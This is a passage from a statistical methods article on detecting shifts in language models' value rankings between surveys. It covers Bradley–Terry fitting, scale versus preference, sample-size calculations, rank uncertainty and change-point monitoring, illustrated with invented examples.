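Nearly unanimous answers also make margins unstable. If the model picks honesty 199 times out of 200, the log-odds are 5.29, but at 198 out of 200 they are 4.60. One changed answer moves the margin by 0.70, which is more than the distance between honesty and harm prevention in the invented example.

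When researchers repeat a question, a model's answers are often nearly unanimous. Chandak and colleagues gave each model 50 medical dilemmas, ten times each, at temperature 1.0. For the median model, at least nine of the ten answers agreed in 82 per cent of the dilemmas. A fit to such answers can still give a value a finite weight if that value wins in some dilemmas and loses in others.

The usual remedy for infinite estimates is to penalize large utilities. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), which rates language models by their wins over one another, subtracts 0.01 times the sum of the squared utilities from the log-likelihood. Newman uses a prior equivalent to giving each item one extra win and one extra loss against an average opponent.

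A penalty shrinks the fitted margin more when there are fewer answers. Suppose the researcher uses a penalty of 1 instead of 0.01 and the model picks honesty 65 per cent of the time at both dates. The fitted margin is 0.61 with 200 answers but 0.51 with 20. A smaller second survey would therefore make the two values appear to have drawn closer. With the penalty of 0.01, the difference would be negligible.

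Chandak and colleagues tested how much penalties changed their results. They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with no overlap. Firth's penalty, which is designed to reduce bias in small samples, changed the profiles by about 0.00001 on average. A ridge penalty, which shrinks all the weights towards zero, changed them by 0.0083 at a strength of 0.1 and by 0.051 at a strength of 3. The last figure is about half the average divergence between two different models.

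### A different mix of questions

Real models don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly, so asking about some pairs more often than others can change the fitted margins themselves, not only their precision. Suppose a model picks honesty over harm prevention 60 per cent of the time and harm prevention over fairness 60 per cent of the time, but splits evenly between honesty and fairness. With equal numbers of questions about each pair, the fitted margin of honesty over harm prevention is 0.13. Without the questions comparing honesty with fairness, it is 0.41, even though the model chooses between the other pairs at the same rates as before.

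Mazeika and colleagues' procedure for choosing questions could cause such a shift, because it favors pairs that seem close. After an update, different pairs may seem close, so the procedure would select different questions. It saves money in a single survey, but reusing the first date's list of pairs is safer for a comparison between dates.

The scenarios also affect the result. Chiu and colleagues calculated separate value rankings for effects on humans and effects on other AI systems. Averaged over ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher out of 16 for effects on humans, while communication ranked 6.3 places higher for effects on AI systems. A second set of dilemmas that affected AI systems more often would therefore make justice appear to decline. Combining answers can also produce a ranking that the model never shows, as in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), where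 aggregating a model's moral choices gave a consistent ranking that matched none of the individual sets of choices.

### Elo scores and the order of the answers

Traditional Elo ratings change after every contest, and the size of each change depends on the ratings at that moment. *am-ELO* (2025) and *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) both point out that the final ratings can therefore depend on the order of the contests.

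Suppose honesty and loyalty start with equal Elo ratings, each contest can move a rating by up to 32 points, and each value wins five times. Honesty finishes 50 points behind loyalty if its wins all come first, and 50 points ahead if they all come last. A 50-point gap is about 0.29 in log-odds. A maximum-likelihood fit gives a margin of zero in either case, because it uses only the win totals. A researcher who kept the model's answers can refit them, but one who has only the old Elo ratings can't correct for the order of the contests.

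### The wrong curve

Every fit assumes a curve that links differences in utility to choice probabilities. If the curve is wrong, equal changes can look unequal. Suppose the true curve is that of the Cauchy distribution, which approaches certainty more slowly than the Bradley–Terry curve. Under a Bradley–Terry fit, a true margin that falls from 0.60 to zero would seem to fall by 0.72, while one that falls by the same amount from 3.00 to 2.40 would seem to fall by only 0.23.

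*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) proposes learning the curve from the data. The method starts with the usual curve and fits the utilities. It then refits the curve to match the observed shares as closely as possible, without letting a larger utility difference mean a lower probability, and repeats the two steps. On simulated contests and on results from football, baseball and tennis, this often predicted unseen results better than ordinary Bradley–Terry and in most cases improved the ranking. Too many repetitions made the predictions worse because the curve began to fit noise. Yamasaki chose the number of repetitions by testing on held-out data.

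The learned utilities can't be treated as ordinary margins, because the curve can be flat around an even split, especially when there is little data. Two values can then have different utilities and still be exactly tied in predicted choices. Fitting a separate curve for each date would also give each date its own units. To compare dates, a researcher would need to fit one curve to both or compare the predicted probabilities.

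A better curve can't fix every misfit. Chawla and colleagues found inconsistencies that no rising curve could explain, even when they looked at one prompt wording and one option order at a time.

### When the labels change

Studies that infer values from dilemmas need someone to decide which values each option serves. Chandak and colleagues labelled whether each treatment in their 50 dilemmas promoted, violated or was neutral towards each of the four values. They then fitted weights that predict a model's choices from the labels.

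To test the labels, eight physicians relabelled the dilemmas without seeing the original labels, with two or three physicians on each case. On average, two physicians labelling the same case agreed on 59 per cent of labels, and most disagreements were about whether a value was involved at all. The team adopted a new label only if a majority of the case's physicians backed it, which changed 38 of the 400 labels. They then refitted the weights to the same recorded choices.

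Only 2 of the 12 models kept the same full order of the four values, and 6 kept the same top value. Near-ties probably explain some of these changes. For example, Mistral Large's original shares were 22.1 per cent for autonomy and 21.1 per cent for nonmaleficence, so a tiny change could have swapped them. Still, if the researchers had relabelled the dilemmas between two surveys, most of the models would have seemed to reorder their values even if their answers had stayed the same.

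Comparisons with physicians' priorities held up better. When the models were ranked by distance from a panel of 25 physicians, their order had a Kendall's tau of 0.79 with the original order. In another test, the team randomly reset non-neutral labels to neutral. Resetting 5 per cent of them moved the average share by 2.3 percentage points, and resetting 30 per cent moved it by 7.5.

### What to hold constant

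Both surveys should use the same dilemmas, wording, answer format and number of questions per pair in each order. The temperature, the top-p setting and any limit on reasoning should also stay the same. Top-p can discard unlikely tokens before the model picks one. Buchanan and Foster kept it at 1, which discards nothing, because discarding tokens would break the softmax equivalence.

The researcher has to fit the utilities with the same anchor, formula, penalty and treatment of invalid answers at both dates. If they later find a better formula or correct some labels, they have to refit the old answers with the new procedure too. They can do this only if they have kept every answer with its question and option order, not just the fitted utilities.

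Running the first survey twice on the unchanged model also helps. When Chandak and colleagues repeated their dilemmas on three models, 3 per cent of the decisions differed from the models' usual ones. Fewer than 9 per cent differed when the team reworded the dilemmas, and 23 per cent differed when it reversed the ethical considerations.

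## Telling more random choices from two values drawing closer

A margin can shrink because the model has come to favour two values more equally, or because it is choosing more randomly across the board. A fitted margin combines the two:

margin = scale × difference in preference

The *scale* is the factor that turns differences in preference into log-odds, and it falls when choices become more random. Suppose the invented model's scale is 1 at the first date, so its preference for honesty over harm prevention is 0.60. A later margin of 0.30 could equally mean that the preference has halved while the scale is still 1, or that the scale has halved while the preference is still 0.60.

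Sampling temperature is the simplest cause of a change in scale. For single-token answers, doubling the temperature halves every log-odds, as in case A, without changing the model. Researchers who set the temperature themselves can rule this out. But the scale also depends on the size of the logit gaps, which training can change.

Market researchers had the same problem when they compared groups of shoppers. In *The Role of the Scale Parameter*, Swait and Louviere (1993) pointed out that two data sets with the same underlying preferences will yield different coefficients if one is noisier. Halving the scale parameter corresponds to doubling the standard deviation of the noise.

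### Comparing all the margins at once

Noise that affects every choice equally shrinks every margin by the same proportion. To check for this, a researcher can plot each later margin against the earlier one. In case A, the four margins between adjacent values lie on a line through zero with a slope of 0.5. In case B, three of them lie on a line with a slope of 1, because they haven't changed. The fourth, honesty over harm prevention, is below that line, at 0.05 instead of 0.60.

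The distance of the points from a fitted line separates case A from case B, but the line's slope alone does not. A least-squares line through zero has a slope of 0.49 in case B, almost the same as in case A, because the largest margin has the most influence on the line and is also the one that collapsed.

Sampling error in the earlier margins also flattens the line, so the slope tends to be below 1 even if the model hasn't changed. Swapping the axes helps distinguish this effect from a real shrinking of the margins. The slope is again below 1 for an unchanged model, but it is close to 2 if the margins have halved and the errors are small.

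A quicker check is to divide the top margin by the full span from the highest utility to the lowest, which cancels out scale. The ratio is 0.60/1.50, or 0.40, at the first date. It is still 0.40 in case A (0.30/0.75) but falls to about 0.05 in case B (0.05/0.95).

The ratio doesn't show which value moved, though. In case B, harm prevention's margin over fairness rises from 27 to 42 per cent of the span only because honesty's fall has shortened the span. Dividing the margin by the distance from harm prevention to loyalty avoids this, because honesty doesn't affect that distance. The margin is then 44 per cent of the distance at the first date and in both cases.

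Both changes can happen together. If honesty falls as in case B and the scale also halves, the four margins become 0.025, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The last three are half their earlier size, which suggests a scale of 0.5. Dividing all four by 0.5 gives the margins of case B.

### The formal test

Margins estimated from real answers never lie exactly on a line, so a researcher needs to know how much departure chance would produce. Swait and Louviere proposed a test for this, and Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, set out the steps. Applied to a language model at two dates, it compares three fits:

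1. Separate utilities for each date, which takes eight free margins for five values.
2. One set of utilities for both dates, plus a number that multiplies all of them at the second date. This takes four margins and one relative scale.
3. One set of utilities for both dates, with the same scale.

The researcher first doubles the difference in log-likelihood between fits 1 and 2. If the margins changed only in proportion, the result exceeds 7.8 about 5 per cent of the time (a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom). If the result is below 7.8, the researcher compares fits 2 and 3 in the same way, with a threshold of 3.8, to test whether the scale changed.

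The table gives the invented model's results for 200 choices per pair at each date, assuming the observed shares exactly match the stated probabilities.

| Check | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of later on earlier margins | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Top margin divided by span (0.40 at the first date) | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Relative scale in fit 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Fit 1 against fit 2 (threshold 7.8) | 0 | 12 |
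| Fit 2 against fit 3 (threshold 3.8) | 37 | 13 |

Case A passes the first comparison and fails the second, so the scale has changed but the relative preferences have not. Case B fails the first comparison, so the researcher should stop there. Anyone who skipped to the second comparison would conclude that the model's scale had fallen by 31 per cent, when only the utility of honesty had changed.

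Davis and colleagues warn that passing the test can also be misleading. They simulated 5,000 pairs of samples in which one group had consistent preferences and the other chose at random. An analyst who let the scale differ could wrongly conclude that the two groups had similar preferences, because a scale close to zero turns any set of utilities into even splits. Similarly, a language model that had begun answering at random could appear to have kept its priorities. Davis and colleagues advise researchers to report each group's scale and the preferences rescaled to it. For a model, this means publishing the second date's own margins, with their uncertainty, alongside the joint fit.

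### Something has to stay the same

The test gives the same result whether the scale halves or every preference halves. More data would not help, as Allison (1999) explains in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*. If both the underlying effects and the amount of noise can differ between two groups, many combinations of the two fit the choices equally well, so the researcher has to assume that at least one effect is the same in both groups.

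Allison's example uses the careers of 301 male and 177 female biochemists. Each additional published article appeared to raise the odds of promotion by about 8 per cent for men and 4 per cent for women, which looks like a smaller reward for the same work. But the women's coefficients were smaller for every factor in the model, ranging from 0.25 to 0.86 times the men's. Allison suggests that unmeasured factors may have mattered more in women's careers, which would shrink all their coefficients. A test that allowed for this could not reject equal underlying effects (p = 0.13). That result does not rule out a real difference, and Allison presents the example only as an illustration.

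With a language model, a researcher can plan for this assumption by adding control questions unrelated to the values under study, such as choices between a sum of money and an object. If the log-odds on these questions also halve, a general change in scale is the likelier explanation. If only the margins between values halve, the model has probably become more indifferent between those values. The control questions need to be fairly close calls, because unanimous answers, such as always choosing $10,000 over $1,000, reveal little about scale.

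Allison also notes that unequal noise can't explain a change of sign. A positive number multiplied by a smaller positive scale is still positive, so a uniform rise in randomness can shrink honesty's lead over harm prevention almost to a tie but can't reverse their order.

### Noise that varies between values or dilemmas

The checks so far assume that noise affects all values equally. Hensher and Louviere dropped that assumption in *A Comparison of Elasticities*, a study of commuting. They asked commuters in six Australian cities to choose between hypothetical car, bus and rail journeys, combined the answers with data on real journeys, and estimated the noise, or unexplained variance, separately for each means of transport. In the hypothetical choices, it was largest for the bus. Models that assumed equal noise tended to overstate how strongly commuters responded to travel times and costs.

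Noise attached to one value can look like a fall in that value's utility. Suppose honesty's average utility stays the same in Thurstone's model, but its variance rises from 1 to 7 while the other values keep a variance of 1. Honesty's log-odds against each of the other values roughly halve, to 0.30, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.75. A Bradley–Terry fit has no term for this kind of noise, so it lowers honesty's utility and gives a margin over harm prevention of about 0.11, which resembles case B. The error shows up in the raw counts, where the AI model still picks honesty over harm prevention 57 per cent of the time, while the fit predicts 53 per cent.

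The Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues fit gives each outcome its own variance, so it could represent this change. It needs many comparisons per outcome to do so reliably, because a lower average utility and a larger variance both make a favoured option win less often.

When dilemmas differ, a change in randomness alone can also reverse the order of two values in the combined count. Suppose a survey has three dilemmas between honesty and loyalty, and the model's log-odds for honesty are 3 in the first and −1 in each of the others. At temperature 1, the model picks honesty in 49.7 per cent of its answers overall. The share is 52.4 per cent at temperature 2 and 33 per cent at temperature 0. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 puts honesty ahead of loyalty overall, even though the model still leans the same way in each dilemma. Allison's rule about signs holds for each dilemma but can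 fail for the pooled margin, so researchers should also compare the dilemmas one by one.

When researchers pose each dilemma once at temperature zero, as Chiu and colleagues did, utility margins can shrink overall without the model's choices becoming more random. The model may have started to give more weight to other details of each situation, which makes its choices harder to predict from the two values alone. Asking identical questions several times at the temperature used in deployment separates the two explanations, because a more random model will contradict itself more often, while one that gives more weight to details need not.

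### How much scale varies between language models

Buchanan and Foster estimated scale separately from preference in their study of investment choices. They assumed that a portfolio's utility is its expected return minus a penalty for risk:

log-odds = κ × (difference in expected return − β × difference in risk)

Here κ is the scale and β is the model's aversion to risk. The measure of risk is the square of the standard deviation plus the square of the expected return, both in percentage points. Dividing the fitted coefficient on risk by the one on return cancels the scale and gives β, just as the span ratio cancels the scale for values.

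Across 12 models, the scale κ ranged from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Gemma 4 31B, a factor of 38, while risk aversion varied by a factor of nearly four. The fitted equations imply that both Llama and Gemma prefer a portfolio with a 12 per cent return and a standard deviation of 20 per cent to one with a 5 per cent return and a standard deviation of 10 per cent. But Gemma would choose the preferred portfolio more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and Llama only 53 per cent. If Llama had Gemma's scale but kept its own risk aversion, it would choose that portfolio about 99 per cent of the time, so the difference in scale accounts for almost all of the gap between the two models.

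Scale also depends on how researchers ask the question. When Buchanan and Foster replaced their selected portfolio pairs with a random draw, scale (κ) rose by between 7 and 47 per cent in the seven open-weight models, while relative preferences (β) changed by at most 12 per cent. Rewording the prompt had larger effects. A compact version nearly halved Llama 3.1 8B's scale, a change as large as the one in case A, and cut Ministral 3 8B's risk aversion by more than half.

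Reasoning before answering raised the scale in all four models tested. It rose from 0.039 to 0.182 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.31 to 0.61 for Qwen3 8B, but hardly moved for Gemma 2 9B. Risk aversion fell in two models and rose in the other two. Both the scale and the relative preferences could therefore change if a provider adjusts a model's reasoning length between two surveys.

Further training can set the scale directly. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned three versions of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same, nearly neutral attitude to risk, with target scales of 1, 2 and 4, and measured scales of 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991 afterwards. Training can therefore multiply a model's margins while aiming at the same preference. But they deliberately trained on choice probabilities, so the result doesn't show how much an ordinary update changes the scale.

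Differences in scale also affect the interpretation of the team's test with a third, clearly worse portfolio. That portfolio shifted the log-odds far more for Gemma 4 31B (2.7) than for Llama 3.1 8B (0.2), but after dividing by each model's scale, the shift is larger for Llama, at about 4 percentage points of expected return compared with less than 2 for Gemma.

Buchanan and Foster argue that such instability appears only when a model is nearly indifferent between options, and that the order of its preferences stays relatively stable. Every model favoured portfolios that were better on both return and risk, and the models' rankings of three portfolios were consistent in 86 to 100 per cent of the cases tested. But margins between values can be much smaller than the gaps between many of these portfolios, so similar instability could more easily reverse the order of two values.

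More capable models also tend to choose more decisively. Across 18 open and five proprietary models, Mazeika and colleagues found that average confidence in choices between outcomes rose with capability. Part of this rise may be because the position of the options influences more capable models less, since they were also more consistent when the same comparison was presented differently. The scales in the investment study only partly fit this pattern. The larger Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models had higher scales than the smaller ones, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower scale than Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.28 against 0.39).

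A rise in scale can hide a value's loss of priority. Suppose an upgrade doubles the invented model's scale, and honesty's margin over harm prevention stays at 0.60 while the other three margins double to 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40. The model still chooses honesty over harm prevention as often as before, so that margin looks stable. But its share of the span has fallen from 0.40 to 0.25, and dividing the margin by the new scale shows that the underlying preference has halved.

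### Whether uniform shrinkage is a change in priorities

Researchers who study human choices often separate scale from preference. In health economics, *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation* treats differences in the variance of choices as differences in behaviour, not preference. Another health study, *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states*, suggests that a fall in scale towards the end of a questionnaire may be a sign of fatigue. On this view, the model in case A has kept its priorities, because the relative sizes of the gaps between its values haven't changed. Honesty's lead over harm prevention, for example, is still one and a half times harm prevention's lead over fairness.

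Kuha and Mills (2017) argue for the opposite view in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*. Replying to Allison and later writers, they argue that unequal noise is a problem only for researchers who want to measure the hidden quantity behind a choice. Researchers interested in the choice itself can compare choice probabilities directly, because a difference in those probabilities is a real difference.

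Someone who relies on the model cares about its choices. The model initially chooses honesty over loyalty in 82 per cent of conflicts between them, but this falls to 68 per cent in case A and 72 per cent in case B. Uniform randomness therefore reduces honest choices in these conflicts more than the selective fall does, even though the selective fall nearly moved honesty out of first place.

The distinction between noise and preference is also less clear for a language model than for a tired survey respondent. When a model answers with one token at a fixed temperature, sampling is the only source of randomness. If the gaps between its logits halve, "weaker preferences" and "a lower scale" describe the same change. Control questions can show whether the change extends beyond values, but they can't show that the model still has a stronger preference that its answers no longer express.

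Evidence that a model's priorities have shifted towards a particular value should include changes in the relative margins, and case A has none. Its choice probabilities are still enough to fully support the claim that the model now acts against its higher value more often. The remedies also differ. For single-token answers, halving the temperature would double every margin. This would restore the original behaviour in case A, but in case B it would raise honesty's share against harm prevention only from 51.2 to 52.5 per cent.

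## How many choices it takes to detect a changed margin

The margins in cases A and B are exact only because they are invented. A survey of a real model estimates its margins, and repeating the survey would give slightly different estimates. Before reporting that a margin has shrunk, a researcher has to work out how much the estimate could have changed by chance.

### The error in a margin and in a change

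Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a share p, based on n independent answers, as √(p(1−p)/n). A small change in the share changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1−p)) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

standard error of the log-odds = 1 / √(np(1−p))

For the model that picked honesty over harm prevention 129 times out of 200, the standard error is 0.15. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from 0.31 to 0.89.

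A change between two dates contains the errors of both surveys:

standard error of the change = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Dividing the change by this number gives z. If the margin hasn't changed, z falls outside ±1.96 only 5 per cent of the time.

In case B, the margin of honesty over harm prevention falls from 0.60 to 0.05. With 100 direct choices between the two values at each date, the standard error of the change is 0.29, so z is about 1.9, just short of the threshold. Estimates vary between surveys, so slightly under half would detect the fall. With 400 choices at each date, z is about 3.8 and about 97 per cent of surveys would detect it.

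To plan a survey, a researcher can turn the calculation around. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a change at the 5 per cent level requires

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [1/(p₁(1−p₁)) + 1/(p₂(1−p₂))] / change²

where p₁ and p₂ are the choice probabilities at the two dates and n is the number of choices at each.

| Change in margin | Choices needed per date |
|---|---|
| Case B, 0.60 to 0.05 | 220 |
| Case A, 0.60 to 0.30 | 740 |
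| Case A, 0.40 to 0.20 | 1,600 |
| Case A, 0.30 to 0.15 | 2,800 |
| Case A, 0.20 to 0.10 | 6,300 |

For margins this small, n is roughly 63 divided by the square of the change, so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many choices. The last row needs so many choices because the model's choice probability falls only from 55.0 to 52.5 per cent.

### Why repeated answers count for less

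These figures assume that the choices are independent. Twenty answers to the same dilemma are not independent, because anything in the dilemma that pushes the model toward one option affects all of them. Miller found the same problem in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 answers by asking 50 dilemmas 20 times each, and the model's probability of choosing honesty varies evenly from 0 to 1 across dilemmas. The formula for independent answers gives the overall share a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, but the true standard error is 4.3 points. The 1,000 answers therefore give only as much precision as about 136 independent ones. Repeating the same 50 dilemmas more often could never raise this number above 150, so the researcher needs more dilemmas to get a more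 precise estimate.

The simple formula is still correct for a claim about one question, such as the choice Mazeika and colleagues repeated between a kayak and another outcome, but it is wrong for a claim about honesty and harm prevention in general.

Using the same dilemmas at both dates recovers much of the lost precision, because a dilemma that favours honesty probably does so both times. In the example, the estimated change has a standard error of 6.1 points if the researcher uses a separate set of 50 dilemmas at each date. The standard error falls to 2.6 points if the researcher reuses the dilemmas and the model's probabilities at the two dates have a correlation of 0.9.

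Bootstrapping by scenario accounts for both effects. The researcher draws 50 dilemmas at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and keeps all the answers to each one from both dates, including those to reworded and reversed versions. They refit the margins, record the change, and repeat the whole process, including the draw, at least a thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the recorded changes is the interval. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing language models, performs paired and clustered calculations of this kind, using methods that its documentation describes as decades old.

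### What the other pairs add

A joint fit also uses indirect evidence. If the model often picks autonomy over fairness but seldom picks loyalty over fairness, that suggests it ranks autonomy above loyalty, even if it has never been asked to choose between those two.

Researchers can calculate how much this helps by treating the comparisons as an electrical circuit. Each pair of values the researcher asks about is a wire, and its resistance falls as the model makes more choices between the two. Current can also flow between two values through the others, which lowers the resistance between them. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that the error in the fitted utilities scales with the square root of the network's resistance. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) derives an error bound for a single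 pair that depends partly on the resistance between its two items.

For the invented model, detecting the fall from 0.20 to 0.10 takes 6,300 choices if the researcher asks only about autonomy and loyalty, and about 2,700 per pair if the researcher asks about all ten pairs. The second approach takes 27,000 choices in total, so a researcher who cares only about autonomy and loyalty should ask only about that pair. But the 27,000 choices also measure the other nine margins. In case B, 100 choices on every pair raise z for the top margin from 1.9 to 2.9. Asking only about adjacent values would not raise it, because the comparisons would form a chain, with no indirect route between neighboring values.

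The gain depends on the Bradley–Terry formula being right. If the model's choices form loops like the ones Chawla and colleagues found, the other pairs shift the fitted margin away from the direct share, and more data won't correct this. Researchers should publish the direct shares next to the fitted margins.

The error of a fitted margin also depends on how the errors of its two utilities move together:

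variance of (uA − uB) = variance of uA + variance of uB − 2 × covariance of uA and uB

Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, illustrates this with 303 Viennese students who chose between six universities for a term abroad. With Stockholm's utility fixed at zero, St. Gallen's was 0.325 and Milan's was 0.240, with standard errors of 0.043 and 0.044. Both utilities are measured from Stockholm, so an error in Stockholm's position moves them in the same direction and cancels in the difference. Cattelan allows for this and gets a standard error of 0.043 for the difference and a z of 1.98, enough to reject equality in a one-sided test. Treating the two errors as independent would give a z of 1.4.

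The choice of anchor affects the standard errors of single utilities but not of margins. *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) recommends quasi-standard errors, which stay the same whichever item is the anchor. Readers can combine two of them as if they were independent and get approximately the right standard error for any margin.

### Different, nearly tied or unresolved

A survey can show that a margin differs from zero, show that it is close to zero, or be inconclusive. Researchers often confuse the last two. Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, warns that a non-significant result shows only that the sample was too small to detect a difference, not that the two items are equivalent.

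To show that a margin is a near-tie, a researcher needs an equivalence test. They decide which margins are too small to matter, for example those between −0.10 and 0.10, which correspond to choice probabilities of 47.5 to 52.5 per cent. They then test whether the margin is below 0.10 and whether it is above −0.10, each at the 5 per cent level. The margin passes both tests exactly when its 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely within that range.

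The table applies this to the margin of 0.05 in case B, assuming that the estimate is exactly right.

| Choices | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −0.146 to 0.246 | −0.115 to 0.215 | Unresolved |
| 5,000 | −0.005 to 0.105 | 0.003 to 0.097 | Near-tie, leader unknown |
| 10,000 | 0.011 to 0.089 | 0.017 to 0.083 | Near-tie, honesty ahead |

So 400 choices per date are plenty to show that honesty's lead has shrunk. But to have an 80 per cent chance of passing the equivalence test, which would show that the lead has shrunk to a near-tie, the researcher would need about 9,900 choices at the second date.

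Wainer prefers a Bayesian version, which calculates the probability that the difference lies within a "region of practical equivalence". The region is defined in choice probabilities, which are easier to interpret than log-odds.

With 100 choices per date in case B, the 95 per cent interval for the change in margin runs from −1.12 to 0.02. That range includes both a collapse and no change, so a researcher would be wrong to report that the margin was stable.

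A researcher also cannot infer a change from a margin that differs significantly from zero at one date but not at the next. If the estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.20 with 100 choices at each date, z for the margin drops from 2.9 to 1.0, but z for the change is only 1.4.

### Rankings that admit uncertainty

An ordinary ranking gives every value its own place, even when the evidence is thin. Morel-Balbi and Kirkley (2025), in *Learning when to rank*, propose a Bayesian method that lets values share a rank. Values that share a rank have the same utility. The method's prior treats every possible number of ranks as equally likely. The algorithm starts with each value in its own rank, repeatedly merges the two neighbouring ranks whose merger best fits the data, and keeps the most probable ranking it has tried.

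In one simulation, Morel-Balbi and Kirkley assigned each of 50 players one of three strengths. With few matches, their method put all 50 players in a single rank, while Bradley–Terry still produced a full order. Their method recovered the three groups when there were more matches.

A shared rank doesn't show that two values are nearly tied. If there are only two values, the published formula gives them separate ranks once doing so raises the log-likelihood by about 2.1. This takes about 50 choices if the margin is 0.60 and about 420 if it is 0.20. With an unchanged margin of 0.20, the two values would share a rank after a survey of 300 choices but have separate ranks after a survey of 500.

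Another approach gives each value a range of possible ranks. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, compute intervals for all the utility differences, wide enough that every interval contains the true difference 95 per cent of the time. The order of two values is resolved if the interval for their difference excludes zero. A value's best possible rank is one more than the number of values resolved as above it, and its worst is the total number of values minus the number resolved as below it.

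Suppose the invented model answers 200 questions on each pair and the estimates are exactly right. The ranges are then as follows.

| Value | First date | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1 | 1–2 |
| Harm prevention | 2 | 1–2 |
| Fairness | 3 | 3 |
| Autonomy | 4–5 | 4–5 |
| Loyalty | 4–5 | 4–5 |

The ranges show that honesty's first place has become uncertain, although the rank correlation is still 1. The number of full orders that fit the data rises from two to four. *Uncertainty in Ranking* (2021) proves that the set of orders that fit contains the true order at least as often as all the intervals are correct at once. A smaller second survey would also widen the ranges, so the two surveys should be the same size.

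Avelar Menendez and colleagues applied the method to ten language models, using about 140,000 human judgments of their answers. On prompts tagged only as requiring specificity, the method could place Grok-4 first, but it could narrow the ranks of eight of the other nine models only to somewhere between second and ninth or tenth.

The range of ranks for one item can be narrower if the researcher makes no claim about the others. *csranks* (2024), a software package for calculating these ranges, gives the United Kingdom a range of 7th to 23rd in a comparison of countries' mathematics scores. That range is valid for someone who wanted to know only about the United Kingdom, but a claim about the whole table needs simultaneous ranges.

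### Watching many pairs

A researcher who tracks the 16 values in LitmusValues has 15 adjacent pairs to test. If each pair is tested at the 5 per cent level, the tests are independent and no margin has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 54 per cent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, so each pair must pass at 0.33 per cent and the threshold for z rises from 1.96 to 2.94. Detecting the fall in case B with 80 per cent probability then takes about 395 direct choices per date instead of 220. Wainer notes that the correction is too strict when tests overlap, as pairwise comparisons do. Holm's method, which is less strict, tests the smallest p-value at 5 per cent divided by 15, the next at 5 per cent divided by 14, and so on until one fails. Avelar Menendez and colleagues instead simulate the largest error across all the pairs, which accounts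 for the overlap directly.

Researchers can run a single overall test before testing individual pairs. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) presents a test for whether any choice probability differs between two sets of comparisons. The test assumes no utilities, so it can detect changes that Bradley–Terry would average away, and it needs as few as two choices per pair in each set. Applied to football teams in four European leagues, it showed no significant change in their relative performance between two seasons. A positive result would not show which pair had changed.

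Picking out the pair that narrowed most also tends to exaggerate the narrowing, even when some of it is real. With 200 choices per pair at each date, each change has a standard error of about 0.20. If none of 15 margins has changed and their errors are independent, the largest apparent narrowing will still average about 0.35. A researcher can avoid this bias by retesting the selected pair on new dilemmas with both the old and the later model, and reporting only the new estimate. This requires continued access to the old model.

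### Joining more than two dates

Regular surveys let a researcher combine evidence over time. In *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (Bong, Li and colleagues, 2020), the fit for each date also uses comparisons from neighbouring dates, with less weight on more distant ones. This makes estimates possible even when one date has too few comparisons for an ordinary fit.

Smoothing suits gradual changes, but a model update is sudden. Suppose honesty's margin over harm prevention is 0.60 in every survey before an update and 0.05 in every survey after it. If each estimate gives half its weight to the current survey and a quarter to each neighbour, the sequence becomes 0.60, 0.46, 0.19, 0.05. The drop seems to begin before the update, and its largest step is only half the true one. The latest estimate has no later survey to include, so it might give two thirds of its weight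 to the current survey and one third to the previous one. The first estimate after the update would then be 0.23 instead of 0.05. Researchers who know the date of an update should smooth the surveys on each side of it separately.

When the provider hasn't announced an update, a researcher can try to estimate from the model's answers when one happened. Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, assume that utilities stay constant between jumps. Their algorithm divides the comparisons into periods, fits Bradley–Terry utilities to each, and adds a penalty for every extra period so that it doesn't mistake noise for a jump. In their theory, the number of comparisons between jumps times the square of the jump's size must exceed a threshold that grows roughly with the square of the number of items. A jump half as large therefore needs four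 times as many comparisons around it.

Li and colleagues' method analyses a finished record. For continuous monitoring, repeating an ordinary test is unsafe, because 12 independent monthly tests at the 5 per cent level have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Höhle (2010), in *Online Change-Point Detection in Categorical Time Series*, adapts a cumulative-sum alarm to Bradley–Terry data:

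C_new = max(0, C_old + log-likelihood ratio of the latest data)

The ratio compares how probable the data are if a specified change has occurred with how probable they are if it hasn't. Evidence for the change raises a running sum, and evidence against it lowers the sum, but never below zero. The test signals a change when the sum exceeds a threshold.

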